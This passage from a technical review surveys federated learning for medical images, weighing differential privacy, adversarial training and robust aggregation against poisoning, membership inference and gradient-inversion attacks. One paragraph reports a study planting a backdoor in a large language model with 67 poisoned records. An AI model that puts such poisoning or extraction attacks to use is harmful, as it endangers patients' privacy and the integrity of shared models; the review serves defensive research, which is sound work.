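| Private | 1.3 | 3 | 26.6% | 41.3% |
| Private | 1.3 | 5 | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| Private | 1.3 | 10 | 86.9% | 57.2% |
| Private | 2 | 10 | 98.3% | 65.2% |

Epsilon depends on σ but not on $C$, because the added noise is proportional to $C$. The four networks in each column with σ = 1.3 therefore have the same privacy guarantee, but the attack's success rate on the custom network ranges from 22% to 87%. With a threshold of 1, the private custom network was slightly harder to fool than the ordinary one in some tests, though the private LeNet usually was not.

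The rise from 19% to 95% in these experiments comes from the boundary attack and shows that the private model is easier to fool. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) mistakenly cites it as an increase in membership inference, which would mean that the model leaks more about its training records.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, offer a theoretical explanation. Random noise in the updates teaches a network patterns that have nothing to do with the correct answer, and an attacker can exploit them. In their analysis, this adds an error on altered inputs proportional to

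$$\sqrt{T}\,d\,\sigma_n$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps, $d$ is now the number of values in a patch of the image, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. In DP-SGD, $\sigma_n$ equals $\sigma C/B$ for a batch of $B$ records. Raising $C$ from 1 to 10 therefore multiplies this error by ten without improving privacy, which fits the pattern in the table. Larger batches reduce it. Longer training increases it, and if epsilon has to stay fixed, the noise must also grow with $\sqrt{T}$, so the error grows in proportion to $T$. The analysis covers only a very simple network on artificial data.

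### Choosing settings for robustness

In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Zhang and Bu (2022) argue that earlier researchers had chosen poor settings. Zhang and Bu adapted a network pretrained on public images to colour photographs, with an epsilon of 2 and again without adversarial training. They varied the learning rate (the size of each training step), which has no effect on epsilon. The PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255.

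| Training | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Private | 1/8 | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Private | 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 1/16 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | 1/2 | 94.6% | 55.9% |

At its best setting, the private model was slightly more robust than the best ordinary one. But choosing the learning rate by clean accuracy alone would have produced the least robust private model, with clean accuracy three points higher than at the best setting but robust accuracy 54 points lower. The ordinary model had the same problem to a lesser degree.

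Zhang and Bu also prove that clipping can help a much simpler classifier, which learns only a threshold between two groups, one more spread out than the other. In ordinary training, the spread-out group has the larger total gradient and moves the threshold to where clean accuracy is highest. Clipping with a small $C$ gives every record equal influence, so the threshold can end up where it resists altered inputs better. If it moves in that direction, the private classifier is the most robust linear classifier for some size of alteration, but not necessarily the size an attacker would use.

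These findings are consistent with the earlier ones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that private training can make a model more fragile, but that private models can also be robust. The evidence for robustness is weaker on larger images. Zhang and Bu trained networks to tell whether people in 178 × 218-pixel photographs were smiling. Under the same attack, a private ResNet18 with an epsilon of 2 was right 1.3% of the time and an ordinary one 1.2%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so neither network was robust, although Zhang and Bu describe the private networks as almost as robust as the ordinary ones. They had not tuned these networks carefully for robustness.

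Tuning also weakens privacy, because every trial run on patient records reveals more about the patients. Ziegler and colleagues therefore did no tuning. Hospitals could instead tune on a public X-ray collection, provided it resembles their own data.

### Small pictures with both protections

A private model will probably also need adversarial training to resist attacks on realistic images. Thakkar and colleagues tested DP-Adv on three image datasets, using a small four-layer network and pooled data. Epsilon was 3 for the photographs and 1 for the others.

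| Pictures | Clean accuracy, privacy only | Clean accuracy, adversarial training only | Clean accuracy, both | Robust accuracy, adversarial training only | Robust accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.7% | 99.1% | 94.7% | 94.6% | 73.2% |
| Clothing | 81.9% | 85.7% | 72.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| Colour photographs | 54.6% | 66.0% | 43.1% | 33.7% | 24.4% |

On the digits, combining the two protections lowered clean accuracy no more than privacy alone did, but robust accuracy fell by 21 points. On clothing and photographs, the combined model was clearly less accurate on clean images than a model with either protection alone.

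On the photographs, by contrast, the model with both protections kept 57% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 51% for the model with adversarial training alone. The private model's low robust accuracy reflects poor classification overall more than a particular weakness to altered images. The results omit the robust accuracy of the model with privacy alone, so they don't show how much adversarial training improved the private model's robustness.

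Thakkar and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks. On the photographs, adversarial training alone made the attack increasingly successful, and after 100 passes through the data it leaked more than undefended training. With DP-Adv, the attack was right only about half the time, no better than guessing. To address their concern about using many altered versions of one record, they attacked each class of picture separately and found success rates of about 50% to 52%. But a class contains many different records, so this experiment doesn't test their concern, which the composition argument addresses better.

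### The price of privacy on chest X-rays

Ziegler and colleagues, at the University of Potsdam and Philips Research, measured how much privacy alone reduces a federation's performance. They simulated 36 clients. Five split the main CheXpert training set, and the other 31 had between one and 500 images each, from CheXpert's validation set or the Mendeley dataset of children's X-rays. The task was to tell whether an X-ray showed any medical finding.

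Each client ran DP-SGD on its own images, and the privacy guarantee covers single images, not whole patients. The scores below are AUC (also called AUROC) on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the clients.

| Epsilon | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.935 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| 6 | 0.937 | 0.764 |
| 3 | 0.854 | 0.711 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.622 |

DenseNet121 appears to lose no performance at an epsilon of 6. It scored higher there than at an epsilon of 10, which adds less noise, so the average AUC is probably not precise enough to show small losses. Seven of the 22 clients with test images had only three each. A client with one abnormal image and two normal ones has just two pairs to rank, so its AUC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 unless there are ties.

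The five large CheXpert clients give a more reliable estimate. Their AUC fell by an average of 0.03 at epsilons of 10 and 6, and by 0.06 at an epsilon of 3. The losses are modest, but they fall on the clients with the most data, which generally gain least from joining a federation.

The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of epsilon. DenseNet121 with an epsilon of 3 scored about as well as ResNet50 with an epsilon of 10. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that DenseNet121's dense connections may protect it from noise. Its smaller size probably helps too. ResNet50 has more than three times as many trainable parameters, so the noise vector added to its gradient is at least 1.7 times as long relative to the clipping threshold. Both networks used the same standard learning rate, and, given Zhang and Bu's results, tuning the rate separately for each network might narrow the gap.

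Training only the last layer would greatly reduce the resources needed for encrypted aggregation, but it lowered DenseNet121's AUC to 0.714 and ResNet50's to 0.813, even without privacy noise. Both networks had learned their features from ordinary photographs, so hospitals that want to train only the last layer would need a network pretrained on images more like X-rays.

Ziegler and colleagues did not test altered inputs, so their results show only what the privacy half of the combination costs.

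### Privacy, adversarial training and compression together

Usynin and colleagues combined DP-SGD with adversarial training, then compressed the model. They ran experiments on recognising pneumonia in children's chest X-rays and on a standard dataset of colour photographs. The federation had two clients, one of them malicious, so it lacked the honest majority that a filter needs.

The experiments used epsilons of 1.7, 3.4 and 7.0. They altered between 10% and 40% of the training images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ten attack steps. Altering 20% usually gave the best robustness. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by up to 13% for ResNet-18, the larger of the two networks tested. The drop was much smaller when training also used DP-SGD, although a private model starts from a lower accuracy, so its accuracy has less room to fall.

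PGD was the best method of altering training images in the private setting, but with 40% of images altered, training took up to eight times as long as with the single-step FGSM. Based on the number of gradient computations alone, it would have taken about 3.6 times as long. FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest alteration that changes the model's prediction, was unsuitable for training because it took 20 times as long and reduced accuracy to 20%.

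The compression replaced the model's 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers after training. This made the models about 75% smaller and changed accuracy by no more than 1%. It also raised accuracy under some transferred attacks by up to 20%, mainly in models without differential privacy. But it gave little protection against an attacker who had the model itself, as every participant in a federation does. Hospitals should therefore use compression to save memory and not rely on it as a defence.

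Differential privacy had opposite effects on two kinds of attack. When the malicious client put altered images into the training data, DP-SGD greatly reduced the damage, even when those images made up 40% of the data. Clipping limits how much each unusual image can change the model. Usynin and colleagues plot the results of this attack for the colour photographs and report the same pattern for the X-rays.

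DP-SGD can help against someone who corrupts a hospital's images, but only if the hospital runs DP-SGD correctly. In a federation where each hospital clips its own gradients, a malicious hospital that controls its software can skip the clipping and send whatever update it likes.

The protection also depends on the number of corrupted records. *Amulet* (2025) reports that 67 poisoned records installed a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters, and that the backdoor worked 98.9% of the time. DP-SGD reduced this to 2.0% with an epsilon of 1 and 3.6% with an epsilon of 8, but it suppressed the backdoor only while the number of poisoned records was small. The formal guarantee weakens even faster as that number grows. For 67 records together, an epsilon of 1 becomes 67, which guarantees practically nothing, so the reduction measured at that number is an experimental finding that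 does not follow from the guarantee.

Privacy did not help in the same way against transferred attacks, in which someone alters images using one model and tries them on another with the same architecture. In the X-ray tests with an epsilon of 1.7, images altered using an ordinary model left a private model with 30% accuracy and another ordinary model with 5%. But images altered using a private model in some cases fooled another private model almost every time. Boenisch and colleagues had also found that altered images of digits often transfer better between private models than from ordinary models to private ones.

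If two federations train the same architecture with differential privacy and one publishes its model, an outsider could use that model to prepare attacks on the other federation's. Usynin and colleagues attribute part of the private models' weakness to these attacks to their lower accuracy, but say they could not separate this effect from that of differential privacy. They conclude that how well DP-SGD protects a model depends on the attack.

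### Fed-Safe and its missing privacy budget

In *Fed-Safe*, Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen (2023) moved adversarial training from the hospitals to the server. Their three simulated clients trained on brain MRI scans or pathology slides. In the published algorithm, each client trains with differential privacy and the server averages the models. The server then makes altered images, retrains the shared model on them and adds more noise before sending it back. This spares the hospitals the computation that PGD requires, but the server needs suitable images. The paper mentions synthetic samples in one place and the clients' local data in another. If the server used real patient records, the hospitals would lose the main benefit of federation, which is keeping those records on site.

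Darzi and colleagues measured how often an attack changed the model's answer. Their method gave mixed results compared with ordinary adversarial training. At the largest alteration, attacks from one client on the others' MRI models succeeded less often with their method (15% versus 27%). For pathology, attacks on the malicious client's own model succeeded more often (65% versus 54%).

They also report that adding differential privacy improved robustness, reducing the average attack success rate from 12.2% to 9.6% on pathology slides and from 6.4% to 0.3% on MRI scans. The MRI figure is suspicious because it was almost the same for every size of alteration. A model that gave nearly every scan the same answer would also have an attack success rate close to zero, because an attack counts as successful only if it changes the answer. The results table gives no accuracies on unaltered scans that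 would rule this out.

Fed-Safe claims certified privacy but does not state a total privacy budget for its 50 rounds of training. It gives a formula for the noise but not the values of ε and δ or the amount of noise used. One results table has a column headed ε, with values from 0.01 to 0.07, but these appear to be perturbation limits rather than privacy budgets, since the paper uses the same symbol for both.

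A deeper problem is that the noise formula assumes changing one of a client's $m$ records can move the trained parameters by at most $2C/m$, where $C$ limits the length of the whole parameter vector. Limiting the vector's length guarantees only a maximum change of $2C$. The smaller bound would hold if the trained network were the average of $m$ networks, each trained on one record, but training on all the records together doesn't produce that average. If the three clients shared the 2,870 MRI training images equally, noise based on the formula could be more than 900 times too weak to guarantee the intended epsilon.

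Newer medical studies do not appear to have tested the full combination. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification*, from May 2026, covers privacy in federated learning. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, from July 2026, tests gradient inversion, membership inference and poisoning on a system that turns MRI scans into synthetic CT scans, but does not include differential privacy. Doctors use synthetic CT scans to calculate radiation doses, and privacy noise could make the individual values in those scans less accurate.

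## Experiments that add privacy noise and filter out malicious hospitals

Researchers have rarely tested privacy noise and robust aggregation together on medical data. Grama, Musat and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Aggregation for Adaptive Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Healthcare*, tested both on real patient records divided among simulated hospitals. Nayak used artificial records. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, kept the real divisions between hospitals but tested robust aggregation without privacy noise.

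### How noise hides an outlier

Suppose five hospitals report an update for one parameter. Four honest hospitals have values close to 1, and a malicious one has −1. The server uses a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values. Each hospital then adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, as wide as the gap between the honest values and the false one:

| Hospital | Update | Noise | Number sent |
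|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | +1.40 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −2.60 | −1.60 |
| 3 | 1.01 | +0.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.03 | −0.90 | 0.13 |
| 5 (malicious) | −1.00 | +1.80 | 0.80 |

Without noise, the server drops −1.00 and 1.03, and the other three values average 1.00. With noise, it drops the values from two honest hospitals, 1 and 2, and keeps the malicious value, which is now the median, so the average is 0.81. Over many draws, the malicious value would be the lowest of the five only about half the time, so it would get through the filter in nearly half of a model's parameters.

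In a model with a million parameters, hospital-level noise with σ = 1 is about 500 times as wide in each parameter as the typical gap between an honest update and its exact reverse. Hospitals that protect single records need far less noise, so their filters remain more effective.

A malicious hospital that knows about the noise can choose not to add any. In the example, its −1.00 would lie one standard deviation below the honest average, well within the honest range. Malkani tested the same kind of attack, but it exploited the natural differences between hospitals instead of added noise. For each parameter, the attacker sent the honest average minus one standard deviation. On heart-disease records from four hospitals, this lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points when the server used the median and by 0.3 points when it used a plain average. Malkani attributes the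 damage to the median's dependence on the order of the values.

### What clipping achieves without noise

Differential privacy requires clipping, which also helps against attackers. If the malicious hospital in the example sends −100, the plain average of the five noiseless values is −19.2. If the server first clips every value to between −1.5 and +1.5, the average is +0.50, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.6, whatever number it sends. The server has to do the clipping because a malicious hospital can skip it.

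Malkani tested centred clipping, which limits how far each update can lie from a reference point that the server recalculates in every round. The data were heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer records from six regions and skin photographs from six centres, and the models were simple linear ones. For every attack, Malkani also trained a model with the attacker absent. This separates the harm done by false updates from the harm of losing that hospital's honest data. The table gives both, in points on a 100-point scale, for attacks by the largest participant:

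| Data | Attacker's share of records | Attack damage, plain average | Attack damage, centred clipping | Loss from missing data, centred clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 40.9% | 7.2 | 1.2 | 19.0 |
| Breast cancer | 28.6% | 18.8 | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| Skin photographs | 53.4% | 8.5 | 2.9 | 10.4 |

Clipping more than halved the attack damage in all three cases. With only honest participants, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on the cancer and skin data and raised it by 2.5 points on the heart data. But no aggregation rule can replace the missing records of a large hospital. The practical benefit on the heart data was small, with accuracy averaging 65.0% under centred clipping and 64.3% under a plain average across all attackers and attacks. The table excludes the attack whose updates stay within the honest range. Some of the attackers knew the honest updates, but none tailored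 its attack to the server's aggregation rule.

Having few hospitals also limits the choice of filter. To tolerate $f$ attackers, Krum needs at least $2f+3$ hospitals and Bulyan at least $4f+3$, so for a single attacker they need at least five and seven. With four hospitals, a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is the same as the median.

Weighting hospitals by their number of records can disable a filter. One skin centre held more than half of the photographs, so the weighted median always equalled that centre's update. When the centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. Malkani recommends filtering first and weighting afterwards. None of the five X-ray collections in the running example holds half of the images, but MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert together hold 61%.

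### Where the combined defence breaks down

Nayak simulates the DP-BR-FedAvg method with 20 institutions. Each institution trains for three passes over its data, clips its update to a maximum length of 3 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to every parameter. The server computes a trimmed mean for each parameter by dropping the six highest and six lowest values and averaging the remaining eight. The paper carries 2024 publication dates but appeared online in September 2026.

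The 12,000 artificial records have 24 features each. About 30% belong to a rarer class that stands for fraud or high clinical risk, and the institutions have different proportions of it. The five malicious institutions send reversed and doubled updates, whatever the defence. The results after 60 rounds were:

| Training | Accuracy | F1 for the rarer class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 84.1% | 0.722 | 0.400 |
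| Attack, no defence | 67.7% | 0.030 | 1.578 |
| Attack, clipping and noise | 66.3% | 0.024 | 1.571 |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 76.7% | 0.393 | 0.495 |
| Attack, all three | 65.1% | 0.119 | 1.028 |

F1 combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Nayak emphasises that the full method's F1 is about four times that of the undefended model. That score is still too low to be useful, because a model that flagged every record would score 0.46. The full method's accuracy is also below the 70% that a model would get by flagging no one. Adding clipping and noise to the trimmed mean removed most of its benefit. The table has no result for clipping and the trimmed mean without noise, so how much of this loss comes from the noise alone is unknown. Nayak also did not train a model without the five attackers, so part of the gap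 between 84.1% and 76.7% may come from losing their honest data.

Nayak then varied the noise multiplier σ from 0 to 1.8. The full method was clearly more accurate than clipping and noise alone when there was little noise, but its advantage shrank once epsilon fell below about 10. Nayak calls this the study's central finding and describes the epsilons as approximate. They come from the formula

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{q}{\sigma}\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}$$

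where $T$ is the number of rounds and $q$ is the chance that an institution takes part in a round. With $q=1/20$, the main experiment's σ of 0.20 gives an epsilon of 9.3. In the published algorithm, however, every institution takes part in every round. Standard accounting for a server that sees all the updates then gives an epsilon of about 900 for the main experiment, and about 27 even at the highest noise level. The filter therefore lost its advantage at noise levels far too low to hide an institution's participation from the server.

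Nayak compared the trimmed mean with plain averaging, apparently without privacy noise, with 0 to 35% of institutions malicious. Both stayed near the attack-free accuracy up to about 20%. Plain averaging fails at higher shares because the malicious updates cancel the honest ones. If all honest updates were alike and a share $\eta$ of institutions sent theirs reversed and doubled, the average would be $1-3\eta$ times the honest update. It would shrink to a quarter of the honest update at 25% and point the wrong way above one third. At 35%, plain averaging had an accuracy of 32%. The trimmed mean declined more slowly but broke down near 30%, because it can drop only six values at each end, so a seventh attacker's values stay in the average. Nayak advises trimming more than the largest share of attackers expected.

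Grama and colleagues concluded more optimistically that differential privacy "did not significantly impact" how well the models finally performed under the different rules, though their results are less consistent than that. They split 614 training records of women tested for diabetes among ten simulated hospitals, and 207 training records of heart patients among five. Some hospitals flipped the labels in their data and others sent noisy parameters, but none adapted its attack to the defence.

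With privacy noise on the diabetes data, plain averaging failed under attack and Multi-Krum, which averages the updates most similar to one another, did best. On the heart data, Multi-Krum failed even when every participant was honest. The median and adaptive federated averaging (AFA), which blocks participants that repeatedly send suspicious updates, had error rates of about 9% when two of the five participants were bad. AFA blocked both of them but also blocked an honest one, leaving two participants. Grama and colleagues say this did not affect the final model, but their heart test set had just 46 patients, so 9% is about four wrong answers.

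The strength of the privacy protection in these tests is unclear. Each participant released 10% of its parameters with Laplace noise added. Grama and colleagues give two of the noise settings as 0.0001 but don't report a total epsilon for the 50 or 100 rounds. At that setting, the noise should be at least 10,000 times as wide as the largest change that one record is assumed to cause. A network could learn despite that much noise only if the assumed change was tiny, and the paper does not state its size.

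The experiments also tested k-anonymity, which makes details such as age less precise until each record matches at least three others. It made plain averaging more robust on the diabetes data, but on the heart data every method failed under attack.

Two other studies combine similar defences but provide little evidence about diagnosis. In *Privacy-preserving multimodal federated learning pipeline for cyber-resilient healthcare systems*, Tanvir, Rabby and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect cyberattacks on hospital devices and records. In *CASCADENCE*, Hashmi, Shukla and Bhunia (2026) tested their system on handwritten digits, against an attacker who altered images but did not control any participant. Their server did not filter updates.

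### Scoring updates on several signals

A filter that examines several properties of each update can catch attacks that a single test would miss. Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues (2025), in *OptiGradTrust*, score every update on six:

- how poorly a neural network trained on earlier honest updates can reconstruct it
- how closely its direction matches a reference update that the server computes from clean data
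- how similar it is to the other participants' updates
- its length
- the share of parameters that it moves in the same direction as the reference
- its Shapley value, which measures how much it reduces the model's error on the server's validation images, averaged over many random orders of adding the updates

The server learns to turn these scores into weights, so a suspicious hospital counts for less but still contributes. Karami and colleagues found a fixed cut-off too crude because, on brain MRI scans, 25% to 57% of the participants it excluded were honest, depending on the attack.

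Nayak's method averaged 95.0% accuracy over five kinds of attack when three of ten simulated hospitals were attackers and the scans were unevenly divided among the hospitals. The best competing defence averaged 93.4%. But a neural network generated the 6,983 scans, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence. Differential privacy with an epsilon of 8 is optional and none of the results tables covers it, so the reported accuracies come without the privacy guarantee the method was meant to provide.

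The successor study, *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* (Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2026), added 436 real scanning sessions from 376 people, again divided among ten simulated hospitals. In the attack, four hospitals enlarged their updates 30-fold. The method classified 68.1% of the test scans correctly, but undefended averaging did just as well, at 68.3%, so this test can't show whether the defence works. On the generated scans, a single run favoured the method by 89.1% to 78.8%, but the difference disappeared in later experiments that used three repeats and less local training.

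This study did test an attacker who knew part of the defence. The attacker had a copy of the reconstruction network and adjusted the malicious updates until the network could reconstruct them well. The F1 score for detecting malicious hospitals fell from 57.9% to 33.1%, while the model's accuracy stayed at 64.4%. Karami and colleagues credit the remaining layers of the defence for the unchanged accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak because undefended averaging scored 64.3% under the ordinary version of the attack.

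The Shapley value mattered most for accuracy in the single run, but a malicious hospital can still score highly on it. One kept the highest value in all 25 rounds because its data closely resembled the test data.

Karami and colleagues did not test the method with privacy noise. They suggest that its scores might still work under moderate noise, because the scores depend more on the general structure of an update than on exact numbers, but they expect an epsilon below 1 to degrade the scores. They consider the Shapley value the most noise-sensitive of the six scores.

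## Attacks that extract patient data or corrupt the shared model

An attack study shows what an attacker with a certain kind of access could do, such as a server operator who sees every hospital's update. It can't show how often such attacks happen, because only incident records from working federations could show that. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because someone else may find a better method.

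A successful attack gives a lower bound on how much a model leaks, and differential privacy gives an upper bound. If an attacker has a list of patients, half of whom were in the training data, and tries to tell which ones were, an epsilon of 1 limits any attack to classifying at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of them correctly on average, or 73%, ignoring δ. An epsilon of 8 raises the limit to 99.97%, which is effectively no limit.

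### Adversarial training and membership inference

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, but it can also make membership inference easier. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six defences against altered inputs, all on pooled data. Three were forms of adversarial training, and three were certified defences, which train a model so that, for many inputs, its answer provably stays the same under any permitted alteration.

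The attacker guessed that a record came from the training set if the model gave its correct label high confidence, either on the original or on an altered version. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the accuracy of the most successful of these attacks:

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Certified defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 55.9% | 68.8% | 76.1% |
| Clothing | 57.1% | 64.5% | 52.7% |
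| Colour photographs | 57.4% | 75.7% | Not tested on the full set |
| Smartphone movement data | 55.4% | 60.1% | Not tested |

Song and colleagues convert these figures into a "membership advantage", which is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50%. A certified defence trained on only 1,900 face photographs of 38 people raised this advantage from 11.7% to 52.1%, the 4.5-fold increase reported in the abstract. The largest increase from adversarial training was 3.5-fold, on the colour photographs.

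An attacker would usually face worse odds than in these tests. If only one candidate in 100 had been in the training set, and the 75.7% attack was equally accurate on members and non-members, about 97 of every 100 people it flagged would be false alarms. But some records can be much more exposed than average. With a stronger version of the attack on the colour photographs, accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% across classes of picture.

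The likely cause is that robustness carries over poorly to new images. Adversarial training trains a model to give the same answer for every small alteration of each training image. On the colour photographs, the model's robust accuracy was 96% on its training images but only 47% on new ones. An image that the model still labels correctly after alteration is therefore more likely to be a training image. Song and colleagues also removed a few images at a time and retrained the model. Its confidence in the removed images changed more under adversarial training than under ordinary training, so each image had more influence on the model.

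Models trained to resist larger image alterations leaked more information. Increasing the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 8/255 raised the attack's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.7%. Altering only half of the training images lowered the attack's accuracy to 67.2%, while robust accuracy on new images fell only from 46.6% to 43.2%. Altering fewer images also takes less computation.

Some results suggest that the conflict between robustness and privacy is not fixed. On the clothing pictures, models trained with certified defences leaked less than undefended models, though mainly because they fitted their training data poorly. Stronger evidence comes from a regularisation method that makes a model's internal outputs on altered images resemble those on the originals. On the clothing pictures, it raised robust accuracy from 68.1% to 78.7% and reduced the attack's accuracy from 64.5% to 51.5%, but also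 lowered clean accuracy by four points. It helped less on the faces, where the model still leaked more than an undefended one. Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict is fundamental.

They also found that making a model report less extreme confidence scores reduced the attack's success. This could help against outsiders who can only query the model, but a participating hospital has the parameters, so it can calculate the original scores. Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness. When Thakkar and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, membership inference did no better than guessing.

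### Rebuilding images from large batches

A server that sees individual gradients may be able to reconstruct the training images. Large batches normally make this difficult because the gradient is an average over all the images in the batch. *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang, Chen and Li, 2022) showed that adversarial training can remove much of that protection. The attacker was a server that followed the protocol and only examined what each participant sent.

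The attack first estimates each image's features, the list of numbers a network computes just before its final layer, and then looks for a picture that produces those features. Zhang, Chen and Li tried it on 5,000 everyday photographs from ImageNet, in batches of up to 256. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18, they recovered the features of about 3,500 images almost perfectly, compared with fewer than 1,000 for an ordinary ResNet-18. Many of the resulting pictures clearly showed the original object, sometimes down to the branches behind a bird, while ordinary models produced only meaningless patterns.

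There are two proposed explanations for why adversarial training makes images easier to reconstruct from gradients. The first concerns how much each image contributes to the gradient. In the part of the final layer's gradient that belongs to an image's own label, the image's weight is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. If the model is 99% sure of the label, the weight is only 0.01, so other images in the batch can obscure the image. Adversarial training alters the image to lower $p$. If $p$ falls to 0.3, the weight rises to 0.7 and the image stands out. The second explanation is that adversarially trained networks learn features closer to what people see, which are easier to turn back into a picture.

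The result may not carry over to X-rays. The method assumes that no two images in a batch share a label. With 1,000 equally common categories and a batch of 256, an image would be the only one with its label about 77% of the time. With only two labels, pneumonia and no pneumonia, nearly every image would share its label with many others, and the attacker would recover a blend of their features. The experiments also counted the best result from five batches for each image and assumed that participants report after a single training step. Federated averaging usually combines many steps, which makes reconstruction harder. Hospitals that use adversarial training have an extra reason to adopt secure aggregation, which would hide the individual gradients that this attack needs.

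### Three attacks on a brain-imaging federation

*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, a July 2026 study led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, kept patient data divided by the hospital it came from. Its model turns MRI scans of the head into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. The data covered 102 patients at five centres. Four centres, with 79 patients, took part in 20 rounds of training, and the researchers used the fifth only for testing. Scanners, magnetic field strengths and image resolution differed between centres.

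Gradient inversion largely failed to reconstruct the images. After 30,000 steps, the reconstructions showed the rough shape of a head but no identifiable detail. Their structural similarity to the originals was at most 0.16, where 1 means identical. The Karlsruhe researchers attribute this to the network's batch normalisation layers and to federated gradients covering several patients. The second explanation can't apply to this result, because they had reduced the batch to a single image to help the attacker.

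They also call their test an upper bound on the risk. That holds for batch size, but the test used a basic attack from 2019. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, point out that if hospitals upload the means and variances that batch normalisation layers record, an attacking server can use them to reconstruct training images much more accurately. Medical images are especially vulnerable because they resemble one another.

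**Membership inference** succeeded at all four training centres. The server compared each centre's update with the gradient that a candidate pair of MRI and CT scans would produce. This distinguished pairs used in training from other pairs with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99.

The attacker already had the candidates' original scans, so the attack revealed only whether a particular centre had used them. That could still matter if, for example, someone had an unnamed scan and wanted to know where it came from. The paper doesn't make clear whether the non-training scans came from the same centre as the training scans. If they came from other centres, the attack may have partly distinguished scanners instead of patients.

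With secure aggregation, the attack's AUC fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 for Centres A to D. The researchers describe these values as near random, but 0.23 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. An attacker who reversed the ranking would score 0.77. Centre A had only about ten training patients, so its low value may be due to chance. The quality of the synthetic scans hardly changed. The result applies only to an attack that needs individual updates, and doesn't show what someone could learn from the sum of those updates or from the finished model.

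Poisoning meant replacing part of one centre's training images with random noise. The table gives the average error at the fifth centre, in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Each cell lists the error for the usual weighted average first, then for the median. Without poisoning, these errors were 107 and 109 HU.

| Poisoned centre | Patients | 10% noise | 50% noise | 100% noise |
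|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 111 → 111 | 122 → 116 | 192 → 115 |
| B | 14 | 104 → 108 | 117 → 115 | 223 → 111 |
| C | 21 | 119 → 109 | 180 → 119 | 624 → 124 |
| D | 29 | 121 → 109 | 207 → 114 | 787 → 131 |

Under the weighted average, pure noise from either of the two largest centres made the model useless. The median prevented this, but the error at Centre C still rose from 98 to 127 HU when Centre D sent pure noise. The study did not train a model without Centre D, so some of that increase may come from losing Centre D's honest data.

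The median's advantage was less consistent at 10% noise. It had the lower error in 11 of 16 comparisons across the three remaining training centres and the external one. The average did better only when the poisoned centre was A or B, the two smallest, where light poisoning did little harm. When Centre D added 10% noise, the error at Centre B rose from 119 to 135 HU with the average, but only from 109 to 113 HU with the median. The median helped in the cases where light poisoning mattered most, although many of these differences are small compared with the variation between patients.

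The researchers' broader concern is still reasonable. A small distortion can look like an ordinary difference between scanners, and it would carry over into the radiation dose calculation. Routine checks may miss it because they mostly test whether the anatomy looks plausible. The study did not include any dose calculations. An attacker could also make subtler changes than adding random noise, such as shifting the values of one type of tissue.

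The paper describes secure aggregation and the median as complementary but tests them only separately. Because a server can't take the median of updates it can't see, the four centres would need one of the specialised checking protocols to get both protections.

### Sentences from radiology reports

A server that breaks the rules can extract much more than one that follows them. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (July 2026) trained a small language model across six simulated hospitals, using discharge summaries, diagnostic reports and chest X-ray reports. Before sending out the model, their server added a small component designed to make the hospitals' gradients reveal the text. The study used no defences.

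The server recovered between 31% and 44% of sentences exactly. Larger batches reduced recovery only a little. With one version of the model, increasing the batch from 64 to 256 short pieces of text lowered the rate on the discharge summaries from 42.1% to 37.3%. In some training rounds, the largest batches leaked about as much as the smallest.

The exact rates are uncertain. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment for a statistical test, the 42.1% rate rose to 64.7%, though they still rely on the original figures. They report that their original runs varied by less than one percentage point, so something other than ordinary randomness probably changed.

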